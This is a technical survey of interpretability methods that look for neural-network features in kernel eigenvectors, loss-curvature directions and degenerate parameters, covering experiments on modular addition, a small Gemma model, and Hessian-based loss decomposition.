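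At zero squared error, an infinitely wide network's prediction for an input x is that of kernel regression, K(x, X)K⁻¹y. Here K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training point, and y lists the labels. Writing K⁻¹ in terms of the unit eigenvectors ψᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ turns the prediction into a sum with one term per eigenvector:

fᵢ(x) = (ψᵢ · y) × K(x, X)ψᵢ / λᵢ.

Tsilivis and Kempe call each of these terms a feature. The part after the multiplication sign is the formula that extends an eigenvector to new inputs, and the factor in front measures how much of that eigenvector the labels contain. In the three-point model with correct answers 3, 1 and 1, the features of a new input (s, t) are s and t, leaving out the pattern with eigenvalue zero. The prediction for the input (3, 1) is therefore 3 + 1 = 4. If the correct answers were 1, 1 and 2, the second feature would be zero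 for every input, although its eigenvector would be unchanged. This definition therefore discards eigenvectors that are irrelevant to the task, which ranking by eigenvalue alone would not do.

They then scored each feature as if it were a classifier. Its usefulness is its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness is the accuracy that remains after an attacker makes the worst small change to each image. They approximated the worst change with a single step that moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most worsens the feature's predictions. A feature is useful but non-robust if its accuracy is higher than that of always guessing the most common label and falls close to zero under attack.

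The tests used MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's cars and planes, with kernels for several fully connected and convolutional architectures. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the first 100 features were useful but non-robust, and these look like noise to people. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that features at the top of the spectrum are more robust. Gradient descent fits these features first, which could explain why networks often become more accurate but less robust as training continues.

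The top features also looked similar across architectures. Tsilivis and Kempe took a picture of a car and plotted how each feature responds to changes in the pixels, using the kernels of seven architectures. The fourth feature seemed to represent the image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. People can recognise both, but neither is specific to cars or planes, as one would expect from a kernel that doesn't depend on the labels.

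These features come from a kernel, so they may not apply to real networks. To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe calculated adversarial images from the kernel alone and tried them on wide two-layer networks. The images lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks calculated from the networks' own weights, eventually to 0%. However, they had trained these networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel should work well.

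They also tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the robust features, but they couldn't get good accuracy without losing robustness. Although the features add up exactly to the prediction, simply removing the unwanted ones doesn't leave a good classifier.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applied the same definition to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one dataset, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land, so a network can classify most of the images from the background alone. In small convolutional networks, the features with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background. With photographs labelled by hair colour, such features responded more to the background or the edges of the face than to the hair.

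Lim and colleagues explain this with a linear network and clustered data. For example, two clusters might each have a variance of 1 in every direction and a centre at distance 2 from the origin, with the two centres at right angles. One cluster contains 90% of the data. The eigenvalue for a centre's direction is the variance plus the cluster's share of the data times the squared distance, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for the large cluster and 1.4 for the small one, so the network learns the large cluster's direction first. If the clusters have opposite labels, the trained network also gives that direction more weight (0.39 against 0.14). With a variance of 0.01, the weights would be nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Supporters of the kernel view can count this as a success, because the definition picks out what the network relies on even when its designers would prefer it to use something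 else.

### How the eigenvectors change during training

A finite network's kernel can change during training, so its eigenvectors might later represent things that the initial kernel's eigenvectors couldn't. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) tracked the empirical kernel of ResNet-18, a standard image network, through 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed quickly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs.

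To measure how much information the kernel had gained, they froze it at a chosen epoch and trained a new linear model on the gradients. They subtracted the network's existing output so that the model started from an output of zero and any success had to come from the kernel. On CIFAR-10, the initial kernel gave 34% accuracy and the final one 85%. The final kernel therefore made available most of the information needed to classify the images, while the initial one did not.

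In the same experiment, the trained network behaved differently from the linear model built on its final kernel. After ordinary training, the network had essentially no accuracy under attack, while the linear model had 41%. Attacks designed for the linear model also transferred poorly to the network. Loo and colleagues suggest that the two may use different features, because a network's output accumulates over the whole of training and so still contains what the network learned while its kernel was different. By about epoch 30 the network had nearly fitted the data, and the later kernel contributed little to its output. This is a serious problem for reading a network's features from its final kernel alone.

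Loo and colleagues also visualized the top four eigenvectors. They converted each eigenvector u, a list of numbers over 500 training images, into the matching parameter direction Jᵀu, then adjusted an image until the network's gradient on it aligned as closely as possible with that direction or its opposite. Before training, the resulting images were indistinguishable from noise. After ordinary training, they showed some outlines of objects but were still largely uninterpretable. After adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it, they clearly resembled particular classes.

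Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training also made the top 20 eigenvalues account for a larger share of the kernel, which they interpret as the network depending more on its robust features. Loo and colleagues used a different measure and network, and found that adversarial training spread the kernel over more eigenvectors. The effect on the spectrum thus seems to depend on the setting or the measure, but both papers found that adversarial training produces a distinctly different kernel.

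Most networks that people want to interpret haven't undergone adversarial training. For an ordinary image classifier, the pictures are evidence against the view that top eigenvectors are recognisable features. This evidence is limited because it covers only four eigenvectors at a time, and because an image produced by optimisation can look like noise even when the corresponding direction separates real images well.

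### Lin's argument for using the final kernel

Lin starts from the empirical NTK hypothesis, the conjecture that kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training can approximate the trained network's function, even when the kernel has changed a lot during training. Other researchers have confirmed this in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds. Lin adds that a few of the kernel's eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. She argues that if the hypothesis holds, a kernel reduced to its leading eigenvectors should also approximate the network, so those eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the network computes its outputs.

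The reduced kernel works well only if the labels lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, which is a further assumption. With all its eigenvectors, kernel regression reproduces the labels exactly at the training points, however large or small the eigenvalues are. If half of the labels' variation lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, dropping those eigenvectors loses that half. Training often brings the leading eigenvectors closer to the labels, as in deep linear networks, but doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. Lin presents the theory only as initial motivation and relies on experiments to test the idea.

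The experiments use per-class, flattened and layerwise kernels. The per-class kernel covers one output at a time, while the flattened kernel stacks all outputs together. For the modular-addition network, the per-class kernel has 841 rows and the flattened kernel has 24,389. A layerwise kernel includes only the gradients with respect to one layer's parameters, so the layerwise kernels sum to the full kernel. In the three-point model, treating θ₁ as its own layer gives a kernel whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 1, 2). Layerwise kernels can show where in a network a feature arises, and they prevent a layer with large gradients from hiding the features of other layers.

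Lin also shows what a layerwise kernel measures. Suppose a weight matrix receives activations r(x) and the model's output has gradient g(x) with respect to what the matrix produces. If the matrix acts at a single position, its kernel is

K(x, x′) = [g(x) · g(x′)] × [r(x) · r(x′)].

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the matrix receives similar activations for both and changes to its output would affect the model's output in similar ways. PCA uses only the activations, so any advantage the kernel has over PCA on the same activations must come from g, which captures the effect of those changes.

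For larger models, Lin finds the leading eigenvectors with the Lanczos method, which only requires multiplying vectors by K. Repeated multiplication by K most strengthens a vector's components along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the three-point model, starting from (1, 0, 0) and multiplying by K gives (2, 0, 2), then (8, 4, 12), then (40, 32, 72), which is close to a multiple of the leading eigenvector (1, 1, 2). The Lanczos method speeds this up by combining all the intermediate vectors, and it finds several eigenvectors at once.

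### Modular addition in a small network

Lin tested the kernel on the modular-addition network, whose known features are four families of 28 waves, one family each for a, b, a + b and a − b. She averaged the kernels for the 29 outputs. The resulting spectrum had two blocks of 56 similar eigenvalues, each ending in a sharp drop, so each block could contain two complete families.

To measure the match, Lin took one set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning a block and another spanning a family, squared the dot product of every pair with one vector from each set, and added the squares. The score reaches its maximum of 28 when the block contains the whole family. The first block scored 27.54 for the waves of a and also matched the waves of b. The second scored 26.53 for the waves of a + b and also matched the waves of a − b. The expected score for 56 random directions in 841 dimensions is 56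 × 28 / 841, or about 1.86, and Lin's random controls scored 1.83 and 1.80.

The first block was there before training, which Lin attributes to the way the network receives its inputs. Each number has its own input unit, so two inputs share an active unit only if they have the same a or the same b. The first-layer kernel has the dot product of the two inputs as a factor, so it is zero for all other pairs.

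For a very wide network with random weights, the first-layer kernel is proportional to the square of this dot product. It is 4 if both numbers match, 1 if one matches and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues are then easy to work out:

| Pattern over the 841 inputs | Number of eigenvectors | Relative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | 1 | 60 |
| Functions of a alone or of b alone, averaging zero | 56 | 31 |
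| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

The table supports the claim that the initial kernel favours functions of a single input number, but the kernel doesn't favour waves over other functions of that number. This is weaker than Lin's suggestion that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the initial kernel. The 28 waves of a can be combined into any function of a that averages zero, so a block containing all of them contains every such function, including the one that is high when a is 7 and low otherwise. The score of 27.54 therefore doesn't distinguish waves from other such functions.

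The second block is better evidence because it emerges during training. Its waves of a + b can be combined into any function of the correct answer that averages to zero, so they could appear in any network whose kernel has aligned with the labels. The waves of a − b are more informative because the answer doesn't require them. They are a by-product of this network's method of multiplying waves, which is to square their sum. Finding them in the kernel suggests that the kernel reflects this method as well as the task.

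The second block also develops at about the time the network starts to generalise. Its eigenvalues jump around epoch 90, as test accuracy climbs. The eigenvectors change more smoothly. They start to align with the waves of a + b and a − b well before the network generalises and keep aligning afterwards, and Lin reports that the alignment increases fastest near the onset of grokking. An investigator could use the early alignment as a warning that a network is about to generalise, but only after working out which functions to look for. Lin also found two blocks of the expected size for p = 19, 23 and 31.

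The individual eigenvectors in a block don't match individual waves, because their eigenvalues are almost equal and any mixture of them is also nearly an eigenvector. To separate the waves, Lin adds a rule that ranks the directions within a block by how little they change when a or b increases by 1. The ranked directions closely match waves sorted by frequency, but the preference for smoothness comes from Lin's rule rather than from the kernel.

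An earlier version of the paper also describes a way to interpret a direction without a list of expected features. Lin started from a random input and adjusted it to increase the score of one direction. For a direction matching a wave of b with frequency k, the input developed k peaks across the units for b. Someone who didn't know the direction was a wave could have guessed it from these peaks. However, Lin applied the method to directions that the smoothness rule had already separated, so the result doesn't show that the original eigenvectors would be as easy to interpret.

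### A transformer with two key frequencies

The transformer is a stricter test because it uses only a few frequencies, so finding every function of a would not be enough. Lin trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 841 pairs, with p = 29 and cross-entropy loss. In the run she examines most closely, it used frequencies 1 and 12. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, so a perfect match with one family scores 4.

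The layers' gradients differed in size by orders of magnitude, so Lin used layerwise kernels. For each layer, she compared the first five eigenvectors with the waves at the two key frequencies, and for the last two layers also the next four. In the table, "inputs" means the sum of a wave of a and the same wave of b:

| Parameters | First five eigenvectors | Next four eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output matrices) | Inputs: 3.86 | – |
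| Input matrix of the MLP layer | Inputs: 3.89 | – |
| Output matrix of the MLP layer | Inputs: 3.90 | Waves of a + b: 3.94 |
| Unembedding (the final matrix) | Waves of a + b: 3.97 | Inputs: 3.92 |

The random controls scored between 0.10 and 0.16. Lin suspects there are five leading eigenvectors instead of four because they also include a pattern nearly constant across inputs. The results also fit the order of the computation, since the waves of a + b become most prominent at the end.

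In four more training runs with two to four key frequencies, 22 of the 24 comparisons recovered more than half of the expected family, but the match was weaker than in the first run. In one run that reached only 67% test accuracy, most scores were between 54% and 68% of the maximum. The run that reached 100% accuracy had scores between 68% and 99%. Sharp drops in the spectrum also appeared inconsistently, so an investigator who didn't know the key frequencies might struggle to decide how many eigenvectors to keep. Lin thinks the weaker runs may not have finished training.

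These results are better evidence than those from the first network that leading eigenvectors can pick out what a particular model uses. But two of the four kernels can be computed from activations alone, without gradients. For the unembedding matrix, the factor g in the layerwise formula is the same for every input, so the per-class kernel is the table of dot products between activations. Its eigenvectors are those PCA gives without subtracting the mean. The same is true of the MLP's output matrix in this model, because everything after it is linear. Of the four, gradients could add something to the activations only for the attention and MLP input matrices.

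### Grammar in a language model

Lin also tests a pretrained language model in the latest version of the paper, which the website of the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026. The model is Gemma-3-270M, a small open model from Google with 270 million parameters. Lin used 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage stops partway through, and the model has to predict the next word.

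The model scores about 256,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), so a flattened kernel for 1,024 passages would have more than 260 million rows, which is impractical. Lin avoided building a vocabulary-sized matrix by using gradients at the final layer. The token scores are a linear function of the normalised activations there, which have only 640 components, so the gradients of those components are enough to recover the gradients of all the scores. She then used the Lanczos method to find 25 leading directions for each layer.

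No one has a complete list of the features that Gemma uses, so Lin compared the directions with 14 grammatical labels that software had assigned to the next word. Eight were parts of speech, such as noun, verb and punctuation, and six were finer properties, such as plural or past tense. For example, one passage that ends with "Lily ran to the" has the label "noun" because the next word is "kitchen".

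For each label, Lin measured how well each direction separated passages with the label from passages without it. She used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the label ranks above a randomly chosen passage without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. She then compared the best direction for each label with the best from the same number of PCA directions.

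The kernel beat PCA on 13 of the 14 labels. Lin then repeated the test on three new samples of passages. The kernel won on all 14 labels in the first and on 11 of 14 in the second. In the third, one label had too few examples to include, and the kernel won on 11 of the remaining 13. Its average lead over PCA in the three repeats was about 0.03. The table gives some of the scores, with the kernel's first and PCA's second:

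| Label of the next word | First repeat | Second repeat | Third repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.90 |
| Pronoun | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Past tense | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Plural | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.85, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.84 |
| Punctuation | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.86 |

Choosing the best of 450 directions, 25 from each of the model's 18 layers, raises the scores of both methods, but luck can't explain scores this high. For a label with 30 examples, the minimum Lin allowed for the finer labels, the best of 450 directions unrelated to the label would score about 0.67. The lowest kernel score in the three repeats was 0.76. Some of these directions clearly contain information about grammar, and the kernel's best direction usually contains somewhat more than PCA's.

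The choice of labels may have favoured the kernel, however. They all describe the next word, and the kernel is computed from the gradients of the model's prediction of that word. If two passages both call for a noun, a small change in the parameters is likely to affect the model's predictions for them in similar ways, so the kernel will tend to give them a high similarity. PCA doesn't use these gradients, and its leading directions may reflect other things in the activations, such as the story's topic or the words just before the end. In all three repeats, the kernel's best direction for every label came from the last seven layers, where the activations are presumably most closely related to the next word. Labels for an earlier word, or for who is in the story, would be a fairer test of whether the kernel finds features in general.

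PCA is also a weak baseline, because it can't separate features in superposition. Lin's comparison doesn't include sparse autoencoders or individual neurons, and a lead of 0.03 over PCA doesn't show that the kernel would outperform either.

Lin also acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and the dataset small. A direction can separate nouns from other words without the model using it to predict nouns. Testing whether the model uses it would require changing the model along that direction and checking whether its predictions of nouns changed more than its other predictions. Lin did not do this with Gemma. The lack of such a test mattered less for the modular-addition networks, because earlier work had already established how they compute their answers.

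## The view that features are directions of high loss curvature

Each kernel eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in parameter space, and some researchers look for features among these directions instead. They hold that the parameter directions to which the loss or the output distribution is most sensitive carry what a network has learned. Because training moves the parameters, an investigator can track the network's movement along one direction and see which examples the network gets better at as it moves.

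Sensitivity here usually means curvature, so the candidate directions are the leading eigenvectors of the loss Hessian or the Fisher information.

### The few large eigenvalues of a classifier

The Hessian of a trained classifier typically has a bulk of eigenvalues close to zero and a few much larger outliers. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) studied what determines the number of outliers by training networks with two hidden layers of 30 units on generated data with one cluster per class. They used 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, and the number of outliers matched the number of classes every time. A larger network had a larger bulk but about the same outliers, while more complex data produced more outliers. This is encouraging for the curvature view, since a network's features should depend more on its task than on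 its spare capacity.

The outliers also seem to be largely a product of training. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that they are absent, or smaller and fewer, when training starts.

*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) explains where the outliers in the Hessian's spectrum come from. Papyan had earlier found the same pattern in networks with tens of millions of parameters, and had traced the outliers to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian and most of the bulk to the other part. The choice between the Hessian and the Fisher information therefore matters little at the top of the spectrum.

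Each image contributes one gradient for each possible answer. This gradient measures how the parameters affect that answer's score relative to the others. The Gauss-Newton matrix averages the outer product of each gradient with itself, without subtracting the mean gradient. If images of the same class have similar gradients, the average gradient for that class produces a large eigenvalue.

In a simplified example, there are ten equally common classes and one gradient per image. Each class's average gradient has a component of length 5 that all classes share and its own component of length 10, at right angles to all the others. Individual images scatter around their class average with variance 1 in every direction. The matrix then has one eigenvalue of 36, nine of 11, and a bulk at 1. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 36 points along the average of all ten classes, so it doesn't distinguish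 between them. The nine with eigenvalue 11 span the differences between classes.

Real spectra have an additional group of eigenvalues, which Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, connects to the wrong answers. With ten classes, the full pattern is:

| Part of the spectrum | Number of eigenvalues | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Largest outlier | 1 | The average over all classes |
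| Next outliers | 9 | Differences between the class averages |
| Small separate group | 90 | Differences between the possible answers, within each true class |
| Main bulk | The rest | Differences between images of the same class |

Papyan tested each explanation by removing the relevant component from the matrix and checking that the matching part of the spectrum disappeared. The spectra of the network's activations have a similar class structure, so PCA could probably find many of the same class differences.

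In a classifier, the leading directions mostly reflect the list of classes, which the network has learned but its designers already knew. Someone interpreting the network would rather know what it uses to tell the classes apart, such as fur or wheels. Properties that vary within a class would contribute mainly to the bulk, where the eigenvalues are small and close together. This limitation may be less severe in language models, which have a class for every token in the vocabulary.

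The leading directions also change during training. Papyan (2019) tracked the average gradients of two networks trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. At first, gradients for the same possible answer were similar whatever the image showed. They began to group by the image's true class only after about 10 epochs in one network and 18 in the other.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured whether directions of high loss curvature persist during training. In networks trained on ten-class image datasets, the space spanned by the top ten Hessian eigenvectors changed little after about the first 100 steps, but the space spanned by the next ten kept changing. Individual eigenvectors within the top space sometimes rotated quickly and sometimes stayed almost fixed. Researchers can therefore track the top space as a whole more reliably than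 any one direction in it.

### Fisher eigenvectors that can be written down

The leading Fisher eigenvectors are known approximately for one simple network. *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information* (Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2025) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers.

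The eigenvalues fall into clusters, and Ho and colleagues worked out which functions of the input correspond to the first three. With d = 10, their formulas give:

| Function of the input x | Number of directions | Eigenvalue | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of x | 1 | 1.67 | 33% |
| A single coordinate | 10 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Products of two coordinates, divided by the length | 54 | 0.013 | 14% |

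The third group also includes differences between squared coordinates, again divided by the length. Together the three groups account for about 97.7% of the sum of all the eigenvalues, however many hidden units the network has. A network with 100,000 output weights therefore behaves much like a model with 65 adjustable numbers. Gradient descent learns the length almost 7 times as fast as a single coordinate, and a coordinate about 19 times as fast as a product.

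This case shows that high-sensitivity directions can correspond to simple functions that people can name. But like the eigenfunctions of an untrained network's kernel, these functions don't depend on the labels. The case is therefore stronger evidence that these directions are simple than that they carry learned skills.

### How POLCA splits up the loss

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) is the most direct test of the curvature view. Language models sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, but their overall loss usually falls smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspected that the overall loss hides many sudden improvements because it averages over examples and abilities that improve at different times. They try to separate these improvements with a four-step method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

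1. **Collect directions.** At regular intervals during training, compute the top eigenvector of the Hessian, after excluding the directions already collected. The result is a set of perpendicular directions, each of which had high curvature at some point in training.
2. **Split the loss changes.** Between one saved copy of the model and the next, multiply the slope of each example's loss along a direction by the distance the parameters moved along it, and add a correction for curvature. Adding these amounts up over time gives each example a separate loss curve for each direction.
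3. **Remove what doesn't improve.** Drop every direction along which the average loss rises over the course of training. For each remaining direction, drop the examples whose own loss rises along it.
4. **Cluster the curves.** Group examples whose curves for a given direction have similar shapes. The algorithm can leave unusual examples out of every group. Each direction has its own clusters, so an example that requires several skills can belong to several of them.

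The three-point model, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, illustrates the second step. Suppose the correct answers for A, B and C are 2, 0 and 2, and both parameters start at zero. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02 raises θ₁ by 0.12 and θ₂ by 0.04. Ignoring the curvature correction, this lowers the loss on A by 0.24 through the first direction and 0.08 through the second. It lowers the loss on C by 0.48, all through the first. The total change in loss on each point would not show that A depends on both directions.

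Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that examples rely on the same skill if their loss falls at the same time along the same direction. They expect Hessian eigenvectors to be interpretable because gradients vary strongly along them, so each could represent a decision the model has to make.

### Carrying digits and Wikipedia text

The first test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. To predict each digit of the answer, the model has to add the right pair of digits, and for many digits it also has to carry a 1 from the previous column. Clustering the ordinary loss curves of 5,000 output digits separated the digit positions fairly well, since the model learns them at different times, but didn't separate the digits with a carry from those without.

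With POLCA, the first direction picked out the thousands digit and the second picked out carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues scored each method by its cluster with the highest share of digits that involve a carry, excluding clusters made up mainly of thousands digits, where a carry just means the answer starts with 1. They also counted the clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", a sharp change after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

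| What they clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss changes along 50 individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| Squared gradients along the Hessian directions | 0.664 | 28.4% |
| Loss changes along random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| Loss changes along Hessian directions, checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 30.4% |
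| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

The score for the ordinary loss is close to chance. If the input digits are random, about 45% of tens digits and just under half of hundreds digits involve a carry. POLCA's best cluster consists almost entirely of carries and contains 74% of the carries that the algorithm assigned to a cluster.

A comparison with random directions in the paper's appendix considerably weakens this result. Random directions have no special relation to curvature, yet they achieve about 85% of POLCA's improvement over the ordinary loss. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from splitting the loss along many directions and keeping the best cluster. Changing only the order in which POLCA visits the checkpoints lowers the score by 0.117, more than the gap of 0.071 between POLCA and random directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose both the clustering settings and the Hessian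 basis because they worked best on this task, so POLCA's remaining lead could be partly due to tuning.

Curvature makes a much clearer difference to the hidden breakthroughs. Both sets of Hessian directions reveal about ten times as many as random directions. This makes sense because a random direction in a space of 9 million dimensions picks up a tiny part of every change in the model. On average, its loss curve is a scaled-down copy of the ordinary one, which is flat late in training. The Hessian directions seem to isolate changes that the ordinary loss hides, but a late change along a steep direction is not necessarily a new skill.

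The second test used a transformer with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues collected 30 directions and dropped 4 because the average loss rose along them. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical label. To find the labels, they used software to tag the part of speech of each predicted token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of a cluster at one of these positions, for example "after punctuation". They then refined the labels by reading the ten passages closest to the centre of each cluster.

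One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". A third cluster, along the same direction as the appositives, contained similar-looking phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list. Predictions for these phrases improved when predictions for the appositives got worse, and vice versa.

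These examples are plausible skills, but 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because nouns and punctuation are common and a direction passes if any one of its clusters has a simple label. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared POLCA with random directions only on addition, where the random directions did well at finding carries. The criterion could also miss skills, because many things a language model learns are unrelated to parts of speech.

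### Steep directions along which nothing is learned

Training appears to take place mostly along the directions of highest curvature. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the top eigenvectors, and suggested that learning might happen mostly there. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained networks normally until the top directions, as many as there were classes, accounted for at least 95% of the gradient's length, then kept only part of each step.

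When Song and colleagues kept only the part of each update along the directions of highest curvature, the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part and kept the small remainder, the loss fell about as fast as in normal training. The networks still had room to improve when the researchers switched to these modified updates. One image classifier, trained on part of CIFAR-10, had reached only about 53% accuracy on its training data by then.

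Song and colleagues explain the result with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), whose curvature is a thousand times greater along x than along y. Gradient descent quickly brings x close to zero and then slowly reduces y. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and the resulting noise keeps pushing x slightly away from zero. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is 10 along x and 1 along y, so it points almost entirely along x. But y accounts for 0.5 of the remaining loss, and x for only 0.05. Training therefore keeps correcting small errors in x, while most of its progress comes from reducing y. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full dataset, with a low learning rate, the gradient quickly moved out of the directions of highest curvature.

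This objection is strong against the idea that the steepest directions show what a network is currently learning, but weaker against the idea that they show what it has already learned. In the example, x is steep and the network learned it first, just as a network with a fixed kernel first learns the patterns with large eigenvalues. A direction can stop contributing to progress because the network has already found the right value along it.

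Kangaslahti and colleagues cite this work and designed POLCA with it in mind. Each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the method finds directions beyond the steepest few, and the third step removes directions along which the average loss rises. This filter probably misses some oscillations, because it keeps a direction if the loss along it swings up and down but ends slightly lower than it started.

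### What the oscillations correspond to

A steep direction may have a recognisable meaning even if the network only oscillates along it. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) argued this in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* before Song and colleagues' paper appeared, and Rosenfeld later co-wrote the POLCA paper. The main example in the 2023 paper is the sky in CIFAR-10 images. Many images with a bright blue background show planes, but some show birds or other things. Moving the parameters in one direction makes the network more likely to answer "plane" whenever it detects sky. This lowers the loss on the planes but raises it on the other images with sky, so the two groups push the parameters in opposite directions.

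Suppose that 70% of the images with sky show planes, and that a single weight controls how strongly sky counts towards "plane". If the network has no other information about these images, its best prediction is a probability of 0.7 for "plane". The gradients from images with and without planes then cancel, but the loss is still very sensitive to the weight. If the sky produces an activation of 10, the curvature on these images is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10² = 21. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.1, so the weight overshoots and ends up 10% further away on the other side.

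To find such groups in real networks, Rosenfeld and Risteski recorded the loss on every training image, selected the images whose loss rose or fell most in a single step, and sorted them by eye. Besides the sky, they found groups with wheels and headlights, which could indicate either a car or a truck. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one pair consisted of passages ending in a colon, where the next token was either "the" or a new line. The appositives and list items that POLCA later found in Wikipedia, whose losses moved in opposite directions, seem to be another case.

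The selected images also had much larger gradients than random ones and much more curvature along the Hessian's top eigenvector, which connects the groups to the direction of highest curvature. This may also fit Papyan's account based on class averages, because moving along the "sky means plane" direction raises the score of one class relative to the others, and a few images with very large gradients could strongly influence a class average.

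Rosenfeld and Risteski also tested their explanation on an image of solid sky colour. As they expected, the network soon learned to respond strongly to it, and its predictions then swung towards and away from "plane" from one step to the next.

Sorting the images by eye is the weakest part of the evidence. Rosenfeld and Risteski publish the unsorted images and consider the groups obvious, but they don't formally define a feature or an outlier, and people easily find themes in small sets of pictures. The oscillating groups also don't always correspond to a concept. When a small network learned to fit a polynomial on evenly spaced points, the two opposing groups were neighbouring ranges of the input.

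The recognisable groups often correspond to properties that the network shouldn't rely on. For example, a blue background doesn't make something a plane. In the test with the sky-coloured block, the network's internal response to the colour slowly shrank after the oscillations began, whereas it kept growing in another network trained with a learning rate low enough to avoid oscillation. The oscillation seems to push the network towards other evidence, so a steep direction can correspond to a property that the network is learning to use less.

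## The view that features appear once redundant parameters are removed

Researchers who take the curvature view look for features among the directions to which a network is most sensitive. A related approach is to start with the directions to which it isn't sensitive at all. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so some of what an investigator sees in the weights depends only on which of these settings training happened to reach. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that this is a central obstacle to reverse engineering networks. They look for a description of the network that stays the same whenever the parameters change but the function doesn't, and they expect it to be easier to interpret.

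### How redundancy hides a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues call this kind of redundancy degeneracy. In the modified three-point model, f(x) = abx₁ + cx₂, setting a = b = 1 gives the same outputs as a = 10 and b = 0.1, but someone reading the second set of weights might conclude that a matters far more than b. Attention heads in a transformer have the same problem on a larger scale, because each head reads information with one matrix and writes it with another, and only their product affects the output. Researchers can study the product instead, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect trained networks to have further, harder-to-spot degeneracy that depends on what the networks have learned.

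Activations have the same problem as weights. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the function doesn't change, but the variance of the neuron's activation rises a hundredfold and PCA may rank it first. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies how much activations can change in networks with one hidden layer when neurons are rescaled, duplicated or added in ways that cancel out. Given enough neurons and a small enough set of test inputs, a ReLU network can keep its function while the pattern of similarities between its hidden activations on different inputs correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen pattern.

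They also describe a solution, which is to choose the version of the network with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Under certain conditions, this removes the neurons that contribute nothing and gives each remaining feature a weight that reflects its contribution to the function. This is good theoretical support for the idea that removing redundancy reveals a computation, at least in shallow networks.

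### Comparing functions with the behavioural loss

Finding redundant parameters requires knowing whether two settings compute the same function, and equal training loss doesn't establish that they do. Suppose the best parameters for the original three-point model are (1, 1). The settings (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) then have the same training loss but give different outputs. The theory also requires the network to be at an exact minimum of the training loss, which trained networks rarely reach.

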